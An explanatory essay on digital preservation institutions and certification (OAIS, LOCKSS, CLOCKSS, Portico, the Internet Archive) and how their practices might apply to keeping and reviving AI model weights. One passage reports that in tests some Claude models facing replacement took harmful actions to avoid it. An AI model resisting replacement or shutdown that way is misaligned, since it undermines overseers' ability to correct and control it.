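# Digital preservation institutions and trusted repository certification, with their application to AI model weights

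## What a digital archive has to do

Digital preservation means keeping digital material intact, findable, understandable and usable over the long term. National libraries do it for books and websites, laboratories for experimental data, and a few specialised bodies for the scholarly journals that university libraries now mostly license instead of buying. A repository is an organisation that takes responsibility for such material, and the term covers its staff and rules as well as its software and other systems. The custodian of a particular set of files is whoever is responsible for them, which may be a repository, a company or a trust. Since the 1990s the field has developed a common vocabulary, a body of engineering practice, and schemes under which outside reviewers certify repositories. AI companies have recently produced a kind of material that is unfamiliar to the field, the weights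 of trained models, which some people want custodians to keep long after the models go out of service.

### Why a backup is not preservation

A backup is a recent copy of files, and it works well for restoring files recently lost to a crash or a mistake. An archive has a harder job because it must outlast all of its components. Rosenthal, Robertson and colleagues (2005) observed in *Requirements for Digital Preservation Systems* that preservation would be easy if the period were short enough, because one could buy media, machines and software that last as long as the material has to. Nothing on the market lasts long enough for an archive, so it must expect every disk, program and file format to fail or fall out of use, and must replace each in turn while keeping the content intact.

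Rosenthal and his co-authors, who worked on LOCKSS ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), sorted what might go wrong into thirteen threats. LOCKSS is Stanford software with which libraries each hold a copy of a journal and check it against the copies at other libraries. CLOCKSS, an archive of scholarly publications that runs on LOCKSS software, uses the same thirteen threats as headings in its planning document, *Threats and Mitigations*. An ordinary nightly backup, with the same staff and budget behind both copies, handles the thirteen threats roughly as follows.

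| Threat | What goes wrong | Does the backup help? |
|---|---|---|
| Media failure | Disks and tapes lose bits slowly, or die at once | Yes, if someone notices in time |
| Hardware failure | A power supply or motherboard burns out | Yes |
| Software failure | A bug corrupts or deletes files | Sometimes; the bug may reach the backup too |
| Communication errors | A network transfer alters data and nobody notices | Not if the damage came first |
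| Failure of network services | A domain name lapses, or a "permanent" link stops working | No |
| Media and hardware obsolescence | Nobody makes a machine that reads the tape | No |
| Software obsolescence | No current program opens the format | No |
| Operator error | An administrator deletes or overwrites the wrong thing | Often |
| Natural disaster | Fire, flood or earthquake | Only if the backup is somewhere else |
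| External attack | An intruder alters or destroys files | Only if the intruder cannot reach it |
| Internal attack | Someone with authorised access does the same | Rarely |
| Economic failure | The money stops | No |
| Organisational failure | The custodian closes or changes its mission | No |

Rosenthal and colleagues concluded that copying is necessary but "far from sufficient", largely because a common cause can damage several copies at once. They warned designers to expect many of these correlated failures. For example, staff make more mistakes while coping with a flood, and a dying disk can push software into an untested state. Estimates of how long a storage system will run before it fails typically assume that faults are independent, so even a small correlation can make them far too optimistic.

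Damage to archived files can also go unnoticed because people rarely open them. A file may sit unread for decades while the damage is copied into each new backup and the last good copy is eventually discarded. Error rates are low but not negligible. Rosenthal and colleagues calculated from the manufacturer's specification for a 200-gigabyte consumer disk of 2005 that about one in 62 attempts to read the whole disk would hit a bit that the drive could not recover.

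According to LOCKSS's *Preservation Principles*, the greatest threats to digital material come from what people do, on purpose or by accident. At CLOCKSS, for example, one engineer, the build master, assembles and signs each software release, and the archive's machines install security fixes automatically within a day. A dishonest build master could slip in malicious code. Anyone who compared the release with its source code would find the tampering afterwards, but CLOCKSS saw no way to prevent it.

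A box of letters will usually survive ten years without funding, but digital files need power, cooling, bandwidth and administrators the whole time. Rosenthal and colleagues advised custodians to plan for budgets that may at times fall to zero. An ordinary backup does not protect against a loss of funding or a bankruptcy. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, explicitly lists backups among the things its archiving platform is not for.

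### OAIS, the common model

The field relies on the Open Archival Information System (OAIS) reference model to define what an archive should do. The model was written by the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems, in which space agencies agree on standards for their data. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes it as ISO 14721, and the third edition came out in March 2025 as ISO's *Space Data System Practices*. "Open" means that the committee develops the standard in open forums; it doesn't imply open access. "Long term" means long enough for changes in technology, or in what the users know, to become a concern, and it may extend indefinitely.

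Dublin Core's *Open Archival Information System* lists three kinds of package that material passes through in an OAIS archive: submission, archival and dissemination. A producer, the person or organization handing over the material, deposits a submission package of files and whatever description comes with them. Staff check the deposit, add what is missing, and build and store the archival package, which contains the files and everything a later user will need to identify, verify and use them. When a user with the right to see the material requests it, the archive creates a dissemination package from the stored one. Other staff maintain the catalogue, run daily operations, and watch for changes that will require action.

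An archive can hold a lot of data without storing it in proper archival packages. Each experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider produces a few hundred petabytes of data (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). But when CERN measured its systems in 2018 against ISO 16363, the standard for auditing repositories, it found that they lacked proper archival packages, among other things.

How much to put in the package depends on who will open it. OAIS therefore requires each archive to name its designated community, the group of future users for whom it promises to keep its material understandable. Keitel and Mitcham (2023), in *Defining the Designated Community*, give the example of geography researchers, who already have mapping software and know how to use it, so an archive serving them need not supply it. The package must include whatever the community lacks, which is called representation information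 in OAIS. It is sufficient if members of the community can use the material without special help, particularly from the person who made it.

A wider community costs more to serve. NASA's space science archive defines its community as people with a college degree in a relevant science, or equivalent experience. Members of the public may also have the data, but staff do not generally commit to helping them use it. Many archives have not defined their community at all. In a quick poll at a 2022 event of the Digital Preservation Coalition, a charity whose members run archives around the world, the vast majority of attendees had no definition. Keitel and Mitcham report a worry that those who do write one are doing so only to satisfy a certification requirement.

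Naming the community is one of six duties that the tutorial *OAIS Reference Model* lists for an archive. The archive must also negotiate for and accept material, obtain enough control over it to preserve it, make sure the community can understand it unaided, follow established procedures, and make the material available. Control is easy to overlook, but a custodian who holds the files without the right to copy or convert them can do little when the format becomes obsolete.

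The OAIS model does not specify how to design an archive. Rosenthal and colleagues found it very useful but complained that almost any system able to store and retrieve data could plausibly claim to conform. CERN similarly warns its own departments that putting files into an OAIS-compliant system does not make a service compliant, because administration and policy count as well. The 2025 edition does a little to address the complaint by introducing "preservation objectives", which ISO hopes will help archives test more consistently whether their information remains understandable.

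### Keeping the bits and keeping them usable

An archive has to keep its files usable as well as unaltered. Keitel and Mitcham give the example of a table of river heights. Even if a custodian preserves every digit for fifty years, a reader can't interpret the numbers if the note explaining that they are heights in metres has been lost. Similarly, a JPEG picture can't be viewed without software to turn its bits into coloured pixels. ISO considers this kind of loss a much greater danger than it was in the past, because digital technologies go out of use so fast. Archives respond by converting files to newer formats, or by emulation, which means imitating an old machine in software so that the original programs still run.

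An archive needs separate checks for whether a file has changed and whether it can still be used. A file has fixity if every bit is unchanged since a recorded moment. A custodian tests fixity by computing a hash, a short value that changes if the file's contents change, and comparing it with the stored value, which archivists also call a checksum. A file that nobody can open can still match its checksum, so the custodian will discover that problem only by trying to use the file.

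Replication means keeping several copies, so that when a check finds damage, the custodian has a sound one to repair from. In the network that CLOCKSS describes, twelve machines on four continents each held the whole archive, and the one in Tokyo could stay down for a long time after the Fukushima disaster without impairing the rest.

CLOCKSS is also a dark archive, meaning that nobody can use its contents until a stated condition, called a trigger event, occurs. For a journal, the trigger event is typically that no publisher offers it any longer. CLOCKSS then puts the content on public web servers under a Creative Commons licence. An archive can also keep a dark copy of material that readers can still access elsewhere. Under CERN's *CDS Preservation Policy*, readers use the laboratory's document server, while the CERN Archives hold a separate preserved copy that readers cannot reach directly.

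Finally, a custodian needs a succession plan for another body to take over its holdings if it fails or closes. CLOCKSS foresaw several technical ways to transfer its content. For instance, a successor could import the content in a common format such as ZIP, or collect it from one of the CLOCKSS machines with a standard web crawler.

### Model weights and the reason for keeping them

Model weights are the learned numbers that, with the right software, make up a trained AI model. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, from the newsletter aicentral, says they contain the patterns the model has drawn from its training data, from facts to habits of reasoning. Some companies keep their weights secret, while others release what are called open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, usually without the training data.

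Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, gives an idea of the size. It has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Moonshot stores weights in a four-bit format, half a byte each, so 2.8 trillion of them take up 1.4 terabytes. Numbers stored at higher precision probably account for most of the rest. The previous year's Kimi K2 had one trillion weights and took up 958.52 gigabytes (Willison, 2025, *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*), so K3 holds nearly three times as many weights in about 1.6 times the space. Mistral's Large 4, released in October 2026, is smaller, with about one trillion weights (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

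These files are modest by archival standards. Kimi K3 fits on a single ordinary hard disk, and the data from one collider experiment at CERN would take up more than a hundred thousand times as much space. But larger files are more likely to suffer silent damage. At the error rate of that 2005 consumer disk, reading Kimi K3 once in full would carry about a one-in-eight chance of encountering an unrecoverable bit.

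The distinction between preserving bits and keeping them usable matters for model weights. A copy of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, has 118 files. The weights take up 96 of them, most about 17 gigabytes each. The others include settings and short programs of a few kilobytes, and without these the large files are close to being that unlabelled column of numbers. Users also need some information from the documentation. Moonshot AI trained the model on conversations that include its own earlier reasoning, so whoever runs it must feed that reasoning back in at each turn, along with the earlier answers. Someone who recovered every bit but not this instruction would run the model in a way Moonshot never intended.

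One reason to hold model weights in trust is that models may have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does not know whether they do, and calls this the most speculative of its concerns about retiring models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights of the models it releases. Anthropic argues that if evidence of such interests turned up later, a company could bring back a model it had stored but could do nothing more for one it had deleted. It is also exploring ways for past models to pursue their interests, which it thinks would matter more if the evidence grew stronger and if something in a model's use had gone against those interests. Such redress would require a model that somebody can still run, so an archive would have to do more than keep the bits unaltered.

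Anthropic describes storage as a small, low-cost first step, and it also has reasons for it that do not depend on models having interests. Researchers can still learn from old models, and some users are attached to them. In tests, some Claude models that faced replacement and had no other recourse took harmful actions to avoid it, and the company hopes that gentler retirement arrangements will make this less likely.

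## Choosing who holds the files

Whoever holds an archive's files also controls who may open them. Four arrangements have each run for at least eighteen years, long enough to compare them. The Internet Archive is a public library that collects what it can and opens most of it to anyone. In a LOCKSS network, each library keeps its own copy. CLOCKSS and Portico are dark archives of scholarly publishing. Publishers and libraries govern CLOCKSS jointly, while a single non-profit organisation runs Portico as a subscription service.

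| | Internet Archive | LOCKSS networks | CLOCKSS | Portico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the copies | The Archive, with sister bodies abroad | Each library controls its own | Twelve host libraries, under one board | Ithaka, the parent organisation |
| Who may use them | Anyone, for most of the holdings | Each library's own readers | Nobody until a trigger event, then everyone | Nobody until a trigger event, then mainly member libraries |
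| Who pays | Donors, grant-makers and customers for its services | Libraries | Publishers about 70%, libraries about 30% | Publishers, libraries, Ithaka and grant-makers |
| Main troubles or limits | A cyberattack, two copyright suits, news sites that block its crawler | Large publishers refused to take part | A late release, followed by a lawsuit | Other libraries' readers cannot open triggered subscription titles |

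### The Internet Archive

Brewster Kahle launched the Internet Archive in San Francisco in 1996 to save web pages before they disappeared. Its Wayback Machine, which shows past versions of websites, reached one trillion pages in October 2025 and captures about 800 million more each day. Jonah Edwards, who manages the Archive's infrastructure, reported in 2026 that it also held 56 million texts, 13 million audio items, 11.5 million films and videos, and 1.3 million pieces of software. The collection totals more than 210 petabytes of unique data and grows by about a fifth each year. The Archive pays for this with donations, grants and fees for services such as Archive-It, which other institutions use to build their own web collections.

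The Archive generally collects web pages without asking first and then shows them to anyone. This approach has let it grow very large but has also drawn opposition. Four large book publishers sued in 2020 over its lending of scanned books. They won in 2023, and a federal appeals court upheld the ruling in September 2024. The Archive did not ask the Supreme Court to review the case, and it withdrew more than 500,000 books from lending. Record companies sued in 2023 over its digitised 78 rpm records, and the two sides settled in September 2025 on confidential terms. Both suits concerned works the Archive was offering to the public. A custodian that had stored the same scans and recordings without showing them to anyone would have been much less likely to be sued.

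In October 2024 attackers stole the records of about 31 million Internet Archive user accounts, including e-mail addresses and scrambled passwords, and defaced the website. Junk traffic also knocked the site offline. The Archive shut its services for several days and restored them in stages. Its founder, Brewster Kahle, said the stored collections were safe, so the harm was mainly to access and users' privacy. The attack also showed how much the public record depends on one organisation's website.

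News publishers now present a different problem, because they can keep their pages out of the Archive. By early 2026, the New York Times, the Guardian and USA Today Co. had begun blocking its crawler because they feared that AI companies would take their articles from the Archive as training data. A few months later, more than 340 local news sites in the United States were limiting the Archive's access, according to Techdirt's *Wayback machine stories*, which drew on an analysis by Nieman Lab. Five of the country's seven largest owners of local newspapers own many of these sites. The Archive has responded by restricting bulk downloads and monitoring bots with Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic. More than 200 journalists signed a petition supporting the Archive. One of them, an editor in New York State, relies on old articles from local papers that have since closed.

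The Archive has also helped to set up bodies in other countries. Its Canadian counterpart opened a headquarters in Vancouver in 2022 and, in 2024, a full data centre that mirrors content from California. Edwards expected further sites in the European Union and the Caribbean to come online in 2026. Internet Archive Switzerland followed in May 2026. Lenz & Staehelin, the law firm that advised on its creation, describes it in *Launch of Internet Archive Switzerland* (2026) as an independent non-profit foundation under Swiss law that shares Kahle's founding vision. Its projects include an archive of generative AI models. Separate legal bodies give the collections some protection that extra data centres alone cannot, since a judgment or bankruptcy that stops the Californian organisation does not automatically bind a Swiss foundation.

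### LOCKSS networks

A library that buys a printed journal owns its copies and can keep them whatever the publisher later does. When journals moved to the web in the 1990s, libraries rented access to the publisher's copy instead, and those that stopped paying could lose the back issues too. In 1998, Victoria Reich, who had helped develop Stanford's online journal platform, and David Rosenthal proposed a remedy to Michael Keller, Stanford's librarian. They recalled in *Paul Evan Peters Award Lecture* (Rosenthal, 2025) that Keller told them they could do what they wanted as long as they didn't cost him any money or get him into trouble.

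Their remedy was the LOCKSS box, a cheap computer that each library runs. It collects the journals the library subscribes to, as long as the publisher has posted its permission online. When the publisher's website fails to supply an article, the box supplies the stored copy. The boxes check one another's copies by voting. No single participant controls all the copies, and each library decides how its readers use what it holds.

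Reich thinks this arrangement is most valuable as protection against insiders. When the US government published on paper, it sent its publications to more than a thousand libraries and had to contact the librarians if it wanted one back. A government can change a document on its own website without telling anyone. In 2008 a group of American librarians formed a LOCKSS network to recreate the paper arrangement for federal documents, and eleven Canadian academic libraries have done something similar. When US agencies removed or altered an unknown number of databases in early 2025, Reich took it as confirmation that insiders are the biggest threat to digital material. She advised making it easy to find some of the copies but hard to find every one.

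The LOCKSS software is free. According to LOCKSS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, membership fees from the LOCKSS Alliance pay for improvements and technical support. Grants funded the programme at first, and the Mellon Foundation later gave a matching grant so that it could move to income from its users. Reich called this a hard sell, because librarians have little left to spend on future readers after serving present ones. The programme built up reserves by keeping its staff small and salaries low.

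Rosenthal admits that LOCKSS became much less decentralised than he had hoped. He wanted several groups to write their own versions of the software, so that one bug could not affect every box. But the other jobs a box has to do proved too complicated for that, and Stanford did nearly all the programming. Charging fees also meant deciding who could join, whereas the original design let any library come and go. Some communities no longer ask every member to run a box. In the MetaArchive Cooperative, for example, some partners host the machines for the rest and share the costs.

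The largest publishers were a more serious obstacle. Many small and open-access publishers were happy for libraries to keep copies through LOCKSS, but Rosenthal says the big commercial ones never were.

### CLOCKSS and Portico

Some of those large publishers did want an archive, if it stayed closed. In 2006 a handful of them, prominently Karen Hunter of Elsevier, suggested one that publishers and libraries would run together. It began full operation in 2008 as CLOCKSS, short for "Controlled LOCKSS". Research libraries host its twelve machines, and its board had seats for twelve libraries and twelve publishers (CLOCKSS, 2022). The archive now holds 65 million journal articles and 586,900 books from 818 publishers, according to CLOCKSS's *Preserving Scholarship for Future Generations*.

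CLOCKSS's *Participating Publisher Agreement* (2024) sets out what publishers pay and what CLOCKSS may do with their files. A publisher with annual revenue below $250,000 owed $265 for 2025, and one with revenue above $200 million owed $31,455. Publishers also pay 25 cents for each new article after the first hundred, up to a yearly cap. They give up the right to take deposited files back, unless CLOCKSS seriously breaks the agreement or closes. A publisher can leave at thirty days' notice, but CLOCKSS keeps the files it already has and may still release them after a trigger event. The same terms bind any later owner of the journal.

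Libraries contribute to CLOCKSS according to their budgets for books and journals. They supply only about 30% of its income, and Reich reported that the gap between their share and the publishers' is widening. Released journals are equally available to libraries whether or not they contribute. CLOCKSS's *FAQs* give libraries other reasons to contribute: a say in the archive's decisions, more influence over publishers that have not joined, and help for small publishers whose journals are most at risk. Reich found it ironic that publishers whom many librarians consider "rapacious" now provide most of the funding for an archive that upholds library values.

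Portico charges libraries for a service that only members get. Ithaka, a non-profit organisation, was developing it when the Library of Congress (2005) awarded it $3 million. Portico argues that a central archive saves libraries the expense of each receiving and storing the same journals. In June 2022, it reported in NISO's *Portico Passes Important Participation Milestone* (2022) that it held more than 96 million articles and 1.6 million e-books, with more than a thousand publishers and a thousand libraries taking part. The smallest libraries pay $1,000 a year for its journal service, according to Portico's *Getting started*, and the largest publishers pay up to $75,000 for its e-book service. The Center for Research Libraries, a consortium that has studied Portico, put the archive's 2014 revenue at about $5.7 million.

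CLOCKSS keeps files in their original formats and converts them later if it needs to, while Portico converts them to an archival format when it receives them. Portico's *Publication License Agreement (E-Journals)* (2016) commits it to preserving the content, but not every link or the look of the page, and Portico need not keep the publisher's original files once it has made its own version. This approach is sensible for journal articles but would be much riskier for weights, because a conversion that rounds the numbers can change how a model behaves.

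### How a dark archive releases a title

CLOCKSS and Portico accept nearly the same trigger events. A trigger event occurs when a publisher goes out of business, drops a title and takes it offline, stops offering back issues, or suffers a catastrophic website failure, and nobody else has taken over the material. The two archives follow different procedures after a trigger event.

At CLOCKSS, a release goes through these steps:

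1. CLOCKSS establishes that the material is unavailable. If the owner of all the rights consents unconditionally, it can go ahead at once, and sometimes does so before the publisher's site closes. Without that consent, the board must find in good faith that no publisher has offered the material for at least six consecutive months.
2. The board tries to contact the publisher at least twice, no less than thirty days before release. It has to consider any reply, including evidence that the interruption is temporary.
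3. The board votes. At least three-quarters of all members in office must approve, and no more than two may object. With all 24 seats filled, a release needs eighteen votes in favour, and any three members can block it.
4. Staff look up the title in the archive's database, copy it from one of the machines, check for retracted articles and prepare web pages. They pass the result to the University of Edinburgh and Stanford, which put it online. In CLOCKSS's *Extracting Triggered Content*, the team estimated two to four weeks for this technical work.
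5. The publisher chooses a Creative Commons licence, and the board chooses one if the publisher has not replied within thirty days. Anyone may then read the material without charge.

Portico's 2016 licence lets it open a title to its member libraries and their readers without a vote. Portico can start the process as soon as a publisher closes down or takes a discontinued title offline, but must wait ninety days if the publisher has only stopped supplying back issues or has suffered a breakdown. It then gives the publisher thirty days' written notice. The publisher can halt the process by giving reasonable assurances that it, or a successor, is providing the journal again. Otherwise Portico opens the title, but must close it again if a publisher resumes access. Portico's *Triggered content* makes an exception for open-access titles, which stay open to everyone.

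The journal *Graft* illustrates the difference in access. SAGE Publications had deposited this journal on organ and cell transplantation in both archives before discontinuing it and taking it offline. CLOCKSS released it to everyone as one of its earliest trigger events, while Portico opened it only to members. In July 2008, *Portico Membership for NUI Galway* (2008), from the Hardiman Library at the National University of Ireland, Galway, told readers that the library's subscription gave them access to *Graft* and *Auto/Biography*, Portico's only two triggered journals at the time.

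Releases have become more common since then, but they are still rare relative to the size of the archives. CLOCKSS lists 82 triggered titles. Portico had triggered 191 by June 2022 and now lists about 240. The number of separate events is smaller, since in September 2018 Portico took over 70 open-access journals at once from the publisher De Gruyter, according to the Center for Research Libraries. About four-fifths of the titles on Portico's list are open access, so a library's membership buys it exclusive access to only about fifty. The main benefit of membership is insurance against losing journals that publishers still supply.

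### What happened to *Heterocycles*

*Heterocycles* was a chemistry journal founded in 1973. When its publisher, the Japan Institute of Heterocyclic Chemistry, joined CLOCKSS in 2011, CLOCKSS announced that the journal would become freely available to everyone after a trigger event. In December 2023 the institute suspended publication and took every article offline, including those libraries were still paying for. The institute cited "various circumstances" in a notice on its website. The Cambridge chemist Jonathan Goodman found out when he went to look up a paper (Chemistry World, 2024).

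Goodman's library found that CLOCKSS had a copy. Alicia Wise, who runs CLOCKSS, confirmed in April 2024 that the run was complete and safe. She said the institute was still considering the journal's future, and that CLOCKSS could release the articles if no successor was found. Under the standard agreement, six months without access would have passed around the start of June.

In *Time to update the CLOCKSS?*, Mounce (2024) wrote that a board member had told him on 30 May, the 181st day by his count, that nobody had yet briefed the board about the journal. He pointed out that every extra day offline harmed the authors, because other researchers could not read their work or easily cite it. He also objected to a board made up entirely of publishers and librarians, with no seats for authors, the taxpayers and charities that pay for research, or the patients who take part in medical trials. Mounce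 offered to join the board himself.

CLOCKSS released the journal on 25 June 2024, and Edinburgh and Stanford each put all 106 volumes online. Scientific articles carry permanent identifiers, called DOIs, which are meant to lead readers to an article even if it moves. Wise's *CLOCKSS triggers Heterocycles* describes how CLOCKSS worked with Crossref, the body that registers DOIs, to redirect about 18,000 of them to the new copies so that old references to the journal could work again. The release came about three and a half weeks after the six-month mark. The delay isn't scandalous, since CLOCKSS had to contact the publisher twice and the technical process takes weeks, but much of the work could have begun before the deadline.

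Chemistry World learned that the institute then took legal action against CLOCKSS. Neither side answered the magazine's questions. Dave Hansen of the Authors Alliance, a non-profit that represents authors, guessed that the institute might be negotiating with another publisher. Free public copies would have made the journal worth less to a buyer. Daniel Himmelstein, a data scientist, expected the claim to fail unless CLOCKSS had made some mistake, but he worried that the legal costs would strain its budget.

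The *Heterocycles* case tested CLOCKSS's power to release a journal without the publisher's request, which it had apparently never used before. When staff wrote *Extracting Triggered Content*, every release had come at the publisher's request, and a procedure that runs smoothly with the publisher's help may be harder to carry out against its will. The current agreement also requires CLOCKSS to take released material off its host sites if the publisher asks. The institute joined years before that version, so its contract may be different. Even under the current agreement, the Creative Commons licence allows others to copy and republish a released journal, so removing it from the two universities would not necessarily remove it from the web.

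### The dispute over closed storage

Internet Archive Switzerland rejects dark archives "because history should not be hidden". Its planned project with UNESCO and others, *Endangered Archives* (2026), would keep copies of records that war, instability or natural disaster might destroy, and it says it will work with Internet Archives around the world to keep the collections accessible. The argument against dark archives is strong for records of public events, since a government that wants people to forget something gains nearly as much if the record is sealed as if it is lost. The argument is weaker where opening the files would endanger people named in them.

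The LOCKSS team objects on practical grounds that archived content inspires little confidence that it will be available or correct if it can be seen only in an emergency. Goodman had the same worry about *Heterocycles*. He said nobody could be sure all the articles were there until readers could see them.

CLOCKSS and Portico each have a partial substitute for the thousands of readers who would notice errors in the course of their work. The CLOCKSS machines regularly read and compare their twelve copies, which readers never open. Portico lets each member library name up to four librarians who can log in and check whether a journal is complete and readable, but who may not pass articles on to anyone else. Comparing copies would not reveal an article that was missing from the publisher's original deposit, because it would be missing from all twelve. A librarian could spot the gap, but only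 by looking at that particular journal.

The main argument for closed storage is that owners are more likely to agree to it. A publisher that depends on subscriptions has little reason to deposit its journals where anyone can read them right away. The history of LOCKSS suggests that large publishers would not accept even library copies that only subscribers could read, but were willing to pay for an archive that nobody could read. That account comes from Rosenthal, who has strong views about large publishers, and LOCKSS itself reports that many publishers take part in both its original network and CLOCKSS. Still, some news sites now block the Internet Archive, which supports the same conclusion. Owners who fear copying will withhold material from an open archive, and much of that material may then have no outside custodian.

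That risk is real even for scholarly work. A study by Martin Paul Eve of Crossref, described in Chemistry World, found no sign in any archive of just under 28% of more than seven million publications. A closed copy is clearly better than none, but it is harder to decide how easily an archive should be able to release it. CLOCKSS opens a journal to everyone, but an owner who objects can challenge the release in court. Portico's more limited release gives owners less to object to, but doesn't help readers without a subscribing library. A publisher can use both archives, as the publisher of *Graft* did.

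### What each arrangement would mean for model weights

Open libraries suit weights that a company has already published. Size would not be an obstacle, since the Internet Archive takes in about 123 terabytes a day, enough for nearly eighty copies of Kimi K3. Nobody would have to decide whether a stored model may run again, because anyone with the hardware could download and run it. But a company that sells access to secret weights would be giving its product away by depositing them there. And if the model turned out to have interests, the library could not stop people from running it in ways that violated those interests.

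Under a LOCKSS arrangement, several universities or national libraries would each hold the weights and decide independently what to do with them. Any of them could run the model even if its maker had lost interest or wanted it forgotten. No company or government could destroy the model by persuading a single custodian. But any holder could also leak the weights, so their secrecy would depend on the least careful one. The arrangement would work for published weights that their maker might later withdraw. A leading AI company is very unlikely to accept it for its best models, given that journal publishers refused it for articles.

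CLOCKSS offers a more promising contract. Its rule against withdrawing deposits would protect a model if the company that made it changed owners or decided to stop preserving it. Anthropic's promise to preserve its models has no such protection as long as Anthropic alone holds the files. However, the CLOCKSS trigger events would suit weights very badly. A journal qualifies for release once no publisher has offered it for six months, and most retired models would meet that condition six months after retirement. Their weights would then go on public websites, and nobody could undo the release. A contract for weights would need different triggers, such as the company's bankruptcy or strong new evidence that its models have morally important interests. It would also have to separate permission to run a model from publication of its weights.

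Similarly, when Portico opens a journal, readers can view articles online and print them for their own research, but its licence does not allow it to hand over the archived files. A custodian of weights could do the same by running a model on its own machines for approved people without giving anyone a copy. It could shut the model down when the reason for running it had passed. Under Portico's rules, the custodian's staff would decide whether to run the model, and the company could stop them by showing that it or a successor was offering the model again.

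For secret weights, the best starting point is probably Portico's form of access combined with CLOCKSS's ban on withdrawal and a board that decides when a model may run. Mounce's complaint that authors and patients have no seat at CLOCKSS would apply even more strongly to a board of AI companies and archivists, because a model with interests of its own would be the party most affected and could attend only if it were run. The board would need someone to represent the model and someone else to represent the people a dangerous model might harm. A high voting threshold is a reasonable precaution against reviving a model that could do damage. But if any three members could block a revival, as they can block a release at CLOCKSS, three companies could keep a model switched off indefinitely, even if it had a claim against them.

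## Packaging a model so that it can be run again

A board that votes to revive a model needs a copy that still runs, perhaps on machines designed after the archive received the files. Archives have worked on this problem with older kinds of files for decades.

### How archives keep files usable

For a spreadsheet from 1995, descriptive metadata such as the title, author and date lets people find the file. Technical metadata records the program and version that wrote it, so that they know what will open it. Provenance records who deposited the file and what anyone has done to it since. If a total looks odd, provenance helps a reader work out whether the author made the mistake or a later conversion introduced it.

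Archives prefer formats that have a published specification and that many programs can read, because a programmer can then write a new reader if the old ones disappear. Even these formats eventually go out of use, and a custodian must then either convert the files, which archivists call migration, or emulate the old machine.

Migration lets staff convert thousands of files at once, and readers can then open them with software they already have. But each conversion may lose something, such as a formula or a rounding rule, and the losses accumulate over repeated migrations, so careful archives also keep the original files.

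Emulation does not change the file and preserves its behavior as well as its content, so it is the better method for games and other interactive works. One emulator can also work for every file made for the same machine. However, users have to learn an obsolete program, the archive needs the right to run it, and someone has to maintain the emulator.

### An archival package for DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek's open-weight model V4 Pro is a good example because the Chinese company published much, but not all, of what an archive needs. DeepSeek released a preview in April 2026, and NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) dates the final version to 13 August. Newer models exist, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026) describes as the largest open model in the world.

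V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights. Most belong to "experts", blocks of weights that the model switches on selectively, so it uses only 49 billion for each token (a word or piece of a word). A package for the preview version would contain ten items.

| Item | What DeepSeek supplies | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files | 64 files, most of them 13.9 GB | There is no model |
| Architecture configuration | A 67-line file giving the number of layers, experts and so on | Nobody knows how to connect the numbers |
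| Tokenizer | A vocabulary of 129,280 tokens, with rules for splitting text | The model receives the wrong tokens and produces nonsense |
| Chat template and system prompt | A 744-line program that formats conversations | The model answers badly, or continues the user's text instead of replying |
| Inference code with pinned dependencies | About 1,700 lines of code and a short list of libraries | A programmer must rebuild the software from written descriptions |
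| Container image | None of its own | Staff must find dozens of old libraries that work together |
| Precision and hardware notes | Full notes on precision, few on hardware | Software misreads the weights, or staff obtain unsuitable machines |
| Licence | The MIT licence | The custodian may have no right to copy or convert the files |
| Model card | A description with test scores and recommended settings | Users choose poor settings and cannot tell whether results are normal |
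| Reference prompts with recorded outputs | Four tests of formatting, none of the model's answers | Nobody can show that a restored model behaves as it used to |

The weight files use the safetensors format, which is a good choice for an archive. Each file starts with a readable list of the name, shape and precision of every block of numbers, followed by the numbers, so a competent programmer could quickly write a new reader. But some settings cannot be worked out from the shapes. For example, the shapes show that a layer has 384 experts, but not that the model uses six of them for each token or multiplies their combined output by 2.5.

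A wrong setting can stop a model from loading. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 4Expert GGUF* offers a variant of V4 Flash, which is smaller than V4 Pro. The variant uses four experts at a time, so a program written for the usual six cannot open it. That failure is obvious, but a model with the wrong multiplier would probably run and give worse answers, which the operator might blame on the model.

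The chat template is easy to overlook. It turns a whole conversation into one string of text for the model, with special markers to show who is speaking. V4 Pro also has markers around its reasoning. For a quick answer, DeepSeek's program inserts the closing marker straight away, so the model replies without reasoning first. The program deletes the reasoning from earlier turns unless the model has tools to use. At the highest effort setting, the program adds a paragraph at the start telling the model to be extremely thorough. These rules can't be recovered from the weights. A custodian would also have to ask DeepSeek for any system prompt, or standing instructions, that its own chat service uses.

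Mistakes of this kind already affect models in use. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that the same open-weight model has performed differently across hosting companies, which is consistent with differences in templates, rounding and serving software.

Software needs exact version numbers. DeepSeek changed its main model code four days after first posting it, so an archive that copied everything on the first day would have the older code. The code also depends on other people's libraries. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Architecture and Code Overview*, an AI-written summary by lzwjava, lists one library with an exact version and several with only a minimum. Someone who installs those several in 2040 will get the newest versions available then, which may not work together. The archive should pin each dependency, which means naming its exact version, and store a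 copy of that version.

A container image bundles the libraries and most of the operating system into one file that runs on many machines. DeepSeek's Hugging Face page gives a command that fetches an image labeled "latest", so the same command will fetch different software after each update. The program in the image then downloads the weights from Hugging Face. Such downloads are common in AI software, according to a discussion at Debian, the free operating system project. An archive should therefore save the image itself and test the whole package on a machine with no internet connection.

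Industry standards help with only part of this. CNCF's *Advancing AI model interoperability with Docker and ModelPack* (2026) describes ModelPack, a standard way of packaging models so that existing container libraries can store them. Harbor's *Cloud-Native AI Model Management and Distribution for Inference Workloads* describes a similar scheme, which puts weights, settings and metadata into one unchangeable bundle and keeps the inference software separate by design. This separation suits a company that changes its software every few months, but an archive must store the software as well.

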